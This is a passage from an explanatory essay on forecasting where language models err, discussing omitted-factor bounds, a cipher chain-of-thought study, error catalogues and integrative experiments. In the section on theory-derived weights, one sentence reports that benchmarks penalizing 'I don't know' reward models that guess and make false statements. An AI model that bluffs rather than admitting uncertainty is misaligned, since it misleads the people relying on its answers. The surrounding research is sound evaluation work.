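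They start from a standard method that combines reweighting with a second model, which predicts the loss (how badly the language model does on an item) from the recorded features. This gives two chances of a correct forecast, since an error in the weights does no harm if the second model is right, and the other way round. But if a relevant factor is missing from the records, both parts can be wrong. Lin and colleagues show that the resulting error in the forecast is at most

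ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

The terms have the following meanings:

- σ measures how far the actual losses are from what the recorded features predict.
- ν measures how much the recorded features differ between the old and new settings, and equals 1 if they don't differ.
- C_Y measures how much of the unexplained variation in losses the omitted factors would explain.
- C_D measures how much the omitted factors add to the difference between the settings.
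- ρ measures how far the changes in the omitted factors coincide with their effects on the losses.

If an omitted factor has no effect on errors, C_Y is 0, and if it is equally common in both settings, C_D is 0. Either way, leaving it out doesn't bias the forecast, so the firm needs to worry only about factors that affect errors and are more common in one setting than the other.

The earlier forecast for a client with longer contracts shows how the formula works. The firm predicted an error rate of 22.5% from contract length, but the true rate was 32.5% because all the client's long contracts were scans. From its own records and the client's mix of lengths, the firm can calculate that σ is 0.26 and ν is 1.67, which gives a product of 0.43. The other three terms, C_Y = 0.24, C_D = 0.95 and ρ = 1, have a product of 0.23. Multiplying the two products gives 0.10, the ten percentage points by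 which the forecast was off.

But the firm couldn't have known the 0.23, because that figure depends on the factor the firm didn't record. If it had cautiously allowed for a product of up to 0.5, it could only have said that the error rate would be between 1% and 44%.

Lin and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on two altered versions of it, one that keeps the logic of each problem and one that changes it. The standard adjustment gave forecasts that were too optimistic for both versions, and more so when the logic had changed. The forecasts relied on representations of the problems from older models such as BERT, and these were almost the same for the originals and the versions with new logic, so the adjustment could not account for the change in logic.

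Lin and colleagues could estimate how strong the omitted factors were by raising their assumed strength until the bound met GPT-4.1's true performance. This requires answers from the new setting, which a forecaster doesn't have. They suggest leaving out a recorded feature instead and measuring how much worse the predictions get, but an unrecorded factor could easily be stronger than the recorded ones.

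A value from one dataset is also a poor guide to another. When Lin and colleagues trained small models to withstand omitted factors, the best assumed value of ρ × C_Y × C_D was around 0.8 for judging the emotional tone of sentences and around 0.06 for detecting hate speech.

### Separating three causes in one cipher task

Researchers can compare the factors, rather than just list them, if they find a task in which each factor can be varied separately. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) returned to the shift ciphers of McCoy's earlier experiments. Those experiments had covered the probability of the answer and the frequency of the cipher, and the new study added the number of steps needed to decode a letter.

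The researchers made seven-letter strings that GPT-4's tokenizer splits into exactly two tokens, and sorted them into five groups by their probability as text. The most probable group included words such as "shrines", and the least probable included nonsense such as "xcbrouw". They encoded each string with all 25 possible shifts and asked GPT-4 to write down each decoded letter in turn before giving the final word. With 100 strings per group, this gave 12,500 items.

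To undo a shift of n places, one can move each letter n places back or 26 − n places forward. If each step carries some risk of error, decoding should be easiest for shifts of 1 and 25 and hardest for 13. But a shift of 13 is by far the most common on the web, so accuracy should peak there if GPT-4 relies on memory. The probability of the answer varies independently of the number of steps and how common the shift is, because every string appears with every shift.

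All three factors turned out to matter. Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew towards 12, rose again for the largest shifts, and had a peak at 13. The published counts for two of the shifts show how the factors work against each other:

| Shift | Answer | All letters right in the written steps | Final word right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Probable | 26% | 53% |
| 4 | Improbable | 21% | 8% |
| 13 | Probable | 16% | 70% |
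| 13 | Improbable | 16% | 26% |

GPT-4's written steps were correct less often for the shift of 13 than for the shift of 4, as one would expect if more steps mean more mistakes, but its final words were correct more often. For the shift of 13, in 55 of 100 cases with probable answers, GPT-4 made a mistake in the steps and still arrived at the correct word, perhaps because it had partly memorized this cipher. For the shift of 4, this happened in 34 cases.

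Output probability could also make the final answer wrong when every step was right, like spelling out S, T, A, Z and then writing "STAY". When the shift was 4 and the correct answer was improbable, GPT-4 got every letter right in 21 cases but gave a different final word in 14 of them.

Prabhakar and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors to predict the log-odds of a right answer. The probability of the answer, the frequency of the shift and the number of steps all had highly significant effects, and the probability of the encoded text did not. But they report only the significance of these effects, not the size of the weights. With thousands of items, even a small effect can be highly significant, so the regression shows that three factors affected accuracy, but not which had the largest effect.

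### How far the cipher results carry

Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar trends, so the three factors weren't peculiar to GPT-4. But their importance changed a great deal with small changes to the task. When Prabhakar and colleagues replaced the letters with numbers and asked for the same shifts, GPT-4 was nearly perfect at every shift, so the number of steps, which had mattered so much with letters, made hardly any difference. A weight estimated on the letter task would have been badly wrong for the equivalent number task.

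Temperature also mattered. The main experiments used a temperature of 0, at which a model always picks the most likely next token. At a temperature of 1, GPT-4's accuracy on the shift of 13 fell from 30% to 0.33%. Temperature isn't in the regression, so it's an omitted factor of the kind that Lin and colleagues describe.

In another variation, GPT-4 was told to think of each decoded letter but write an asterisk in its place. Its accuracy dropped to about what it had been without any steps, which was zero for most shifts. Many answers were words such as "encryption", "Javascript" and "Instagram". Output probability, together with the prompt's mention of a cipher, seems to have become the main influence on the answers once the written steps contained no information.

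The retest of o1-preview suggests that the balance between the factors has shifted since GPT-4, so the study's lasting value is in its design. But even this design relies heavily on a single cipher to separate memory from difficulty, because the other common shifts are also easy. Prabhakar and colleagues say that these factors are hard to separate for most other tasks.

### Can theory or mechanism supply the weights?

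One could try to derive each factor's weight from how developers train the models, without such experiments. Ku and colleagues compare this to using aerodynamics to understand bird flight, since the same principles apply however a bird moves its wings. The best example is probably Kalai and colleagues' result for birthdays, which gives a number before anyone has tested the model.

However, the number depends on counts from the training text, which vendors seldom publish, and it applies to base models. Released models are trained further with other goals, which may reduce some errors and encourage others. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". On these, a model that guesses when unsure will score at least as well as one that admits it, so developers who optimize for the benchmarks may reward false statements. This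 second derivation from a training goal predicts errors for a different reason, but neither derivation shows how much of a released model's error rate is due to rare facts and how much to the habit of guessing.

Finding out what goes on inside the model can also help. Someone who knows that a model reads "DEEPSEEK" in chunks can predict that it will miscount letters in other words too, and that spelling the word out first will help. Knowing the mechanism sometimes also makes it possible to predict which wrong answer the model will give. In the cipher study, GPT-4's wrong letters were often the ones it would get by moving n places forward instead of back. This pattern is more informative than an error rate, because it suggests that GPT-4 mixed up the two ways of undoing a shift.

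But we can know several mechanisms without knowing which will cause the next error. A question about an amended contract may involve finding a clause, noticing that a later one overrides it, and adding months to a date. Researchers could understand how each of these steps fails, and the firm would still need to know how often each one fails on its contracts. For messier tasks, researchers may not know the model's procedure at all, as the search for causal subspaces also showed.

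### Fitted weights and local catalogues

One can rate every question on many factors and fit a statistical model to estimate their weights, as Zhou and colleagues do with their demand levels. The fitted model can show that a factor matters only on hard questions, even if no one can explain why. Its success on held-out benchmarks is the best argument for this approach.

How reliable the fitted weights are depends on the mix of questions used to fit them, though. If two demands always rise together in the training questions, the model may put all the weight on one of them, and its predictions will go wrong on questions where the two differ. This could happen because six of the 19 values predicted errors about as well as the full set, which suggests that many of them carry much the same information. For the same reason, we can't tell from an accurate predictor which demand caused an error.

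In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) propose giving up on general weights. They argue that no finite set of fixes can cover every possible failure if new tasks keep producing new kinds of failure. But a short catalogue of recurring failures may be enough within a *patch*, their term for a fixed combination of inputs, formats, users, knowledge sources, policies, standards for acceptable answers, workflow length and time period. For example, legal review of contracts from one jurisdiction is a different patch from review across several.

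The best argument for this is that errors seem to cluster. Arbuzov and colleagues cite ErrorAtlas, which sorts the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets into 17 categories, with most failures in the first few. They also cite a study of programming errors in which two categories covered 86% of failures. If the law firm's errors cluster like this, it could find the most common kinds by reading a few hundred wrong answers, and it wouldn't need to know whether they're common anywhere else.

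They add an estimate of what it costs to complete the catalogue. They assume that the number of known categories grows at most with the logarithm of the number of failures examined:

known categories ≤ A + 1.85 × ln(failures examined)

If the number of categories found grows as fast as this limit allows, finding five more takes about 15 times as many failures, and finding ten more takes over 200 times as many. Common failures would then take few examples to discover and rare ones very many, which is a problem if a rare one is serious.

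Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that their central claim, that a patch has a finite catalogue, is an assumption they don't prove. The constant 1.85 comes from the final sizes of a few published catalogues, and nobody seems to have published a curve of how a catalogue grows as researchers examine more failures. The claim is also untested on agents and on long tasks with many turns.

A single error category can include failures with many different causes. For example, the larger of the two programming categories appears to be "AssertionError", a message that appears when a check in a program fails, often because the answer was wrong. Where a category does match a cause, fixing that cause changes which one dominates. Giving a model a program to do its arithmetic raised accuracy on one set of hard word problems from 20.1% to 61.5%, and most of the remaining errors were in understanding the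 problem. A list that ranked the causes before the fix would have been wrong afterwards.

Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that a catalogue of errors made for one area will miss failures in the next. This may not matter to a firm with a steady stream of similar contracts. But if the firm wants to know what will go wrong with a new client, this approach requires it to wait for the errors and then sort them.

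### Twenty questions with a language model

Psychologists had a similar argument half a century ago. Commenting on the papers at a symposium, Newell (1973), in *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, complained that his colleagues kept discovering new phenomena and then asking either-or questions about them, such as whether the mind processes things one at a time or in parallel. Each study was sound, but he didn't see the answers adding up to a theory of how the mind works.

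Much research on language models examines one factor at a time. One paper shows that length matters, another that wording does, and others test whether models reason or memorize. Prabhakar and colleagues studied that last question and found that models did some of each, in proportions that depended on the cipher and the word. A yes-or-no test on a single cipher shift could have supported either answer.

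Almaatouq and colleagues later proposed *integrative experiments* as a remedy in the social and behavioural sciences. Researchers would first list the ways experiments on a question can differ, then run many experiments spread over the possible combinations. They would judge a theory by how well it predicts results for untried combinations.

The law firm could do a small version of this with 50 contracts, varying length, scan quality, wording and the number of amendments. Two levels of each would give 16 combinations, so the model would read 800 documents. The model can start afresh with each version, whereas a person would remember the contract from the first reading. Scan quality and length would no longer be correlated, because half of the versions at each length would be clean scans.

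The more usual approach is to start from a standard contract and change one thing at a time. With 800 readings split evenly among the standard version and four altered ones, each comparison would be between 160 readings and 160 others. In the joint design, half the readings have any given feature, so each comparison is between 400 and 400. The joint design would also show whether scans cause trouble only in long contracts, which the one-at-a-time design can't show because it never includes a long scanned contract.

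The firm could then test its conclusions by estimating the effects from the 12 combinations that don't include a long scan and using them to forecast the error rates on the other four. If the forecast is right, the effects of length and scan quality add up on whatever scale the firm has chosen. Otherwise, the firm can't forecast a new combination from the separate effects.

Some factors are hard to vary this way. Researchers can't change how common a cipher is on the web, so studying task frequency properly requires training models on controlled text, which is hardly practical with the largest ones. The design also tests all combinations equally often, so the firm would have to reweight the results to match a client's actual contracts. And it covers only the factors that someone thought to include. If the new client's lawyers write their amendments by hand in the margins, the firm could test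 all 16 combinations without seeing a case like theirs.
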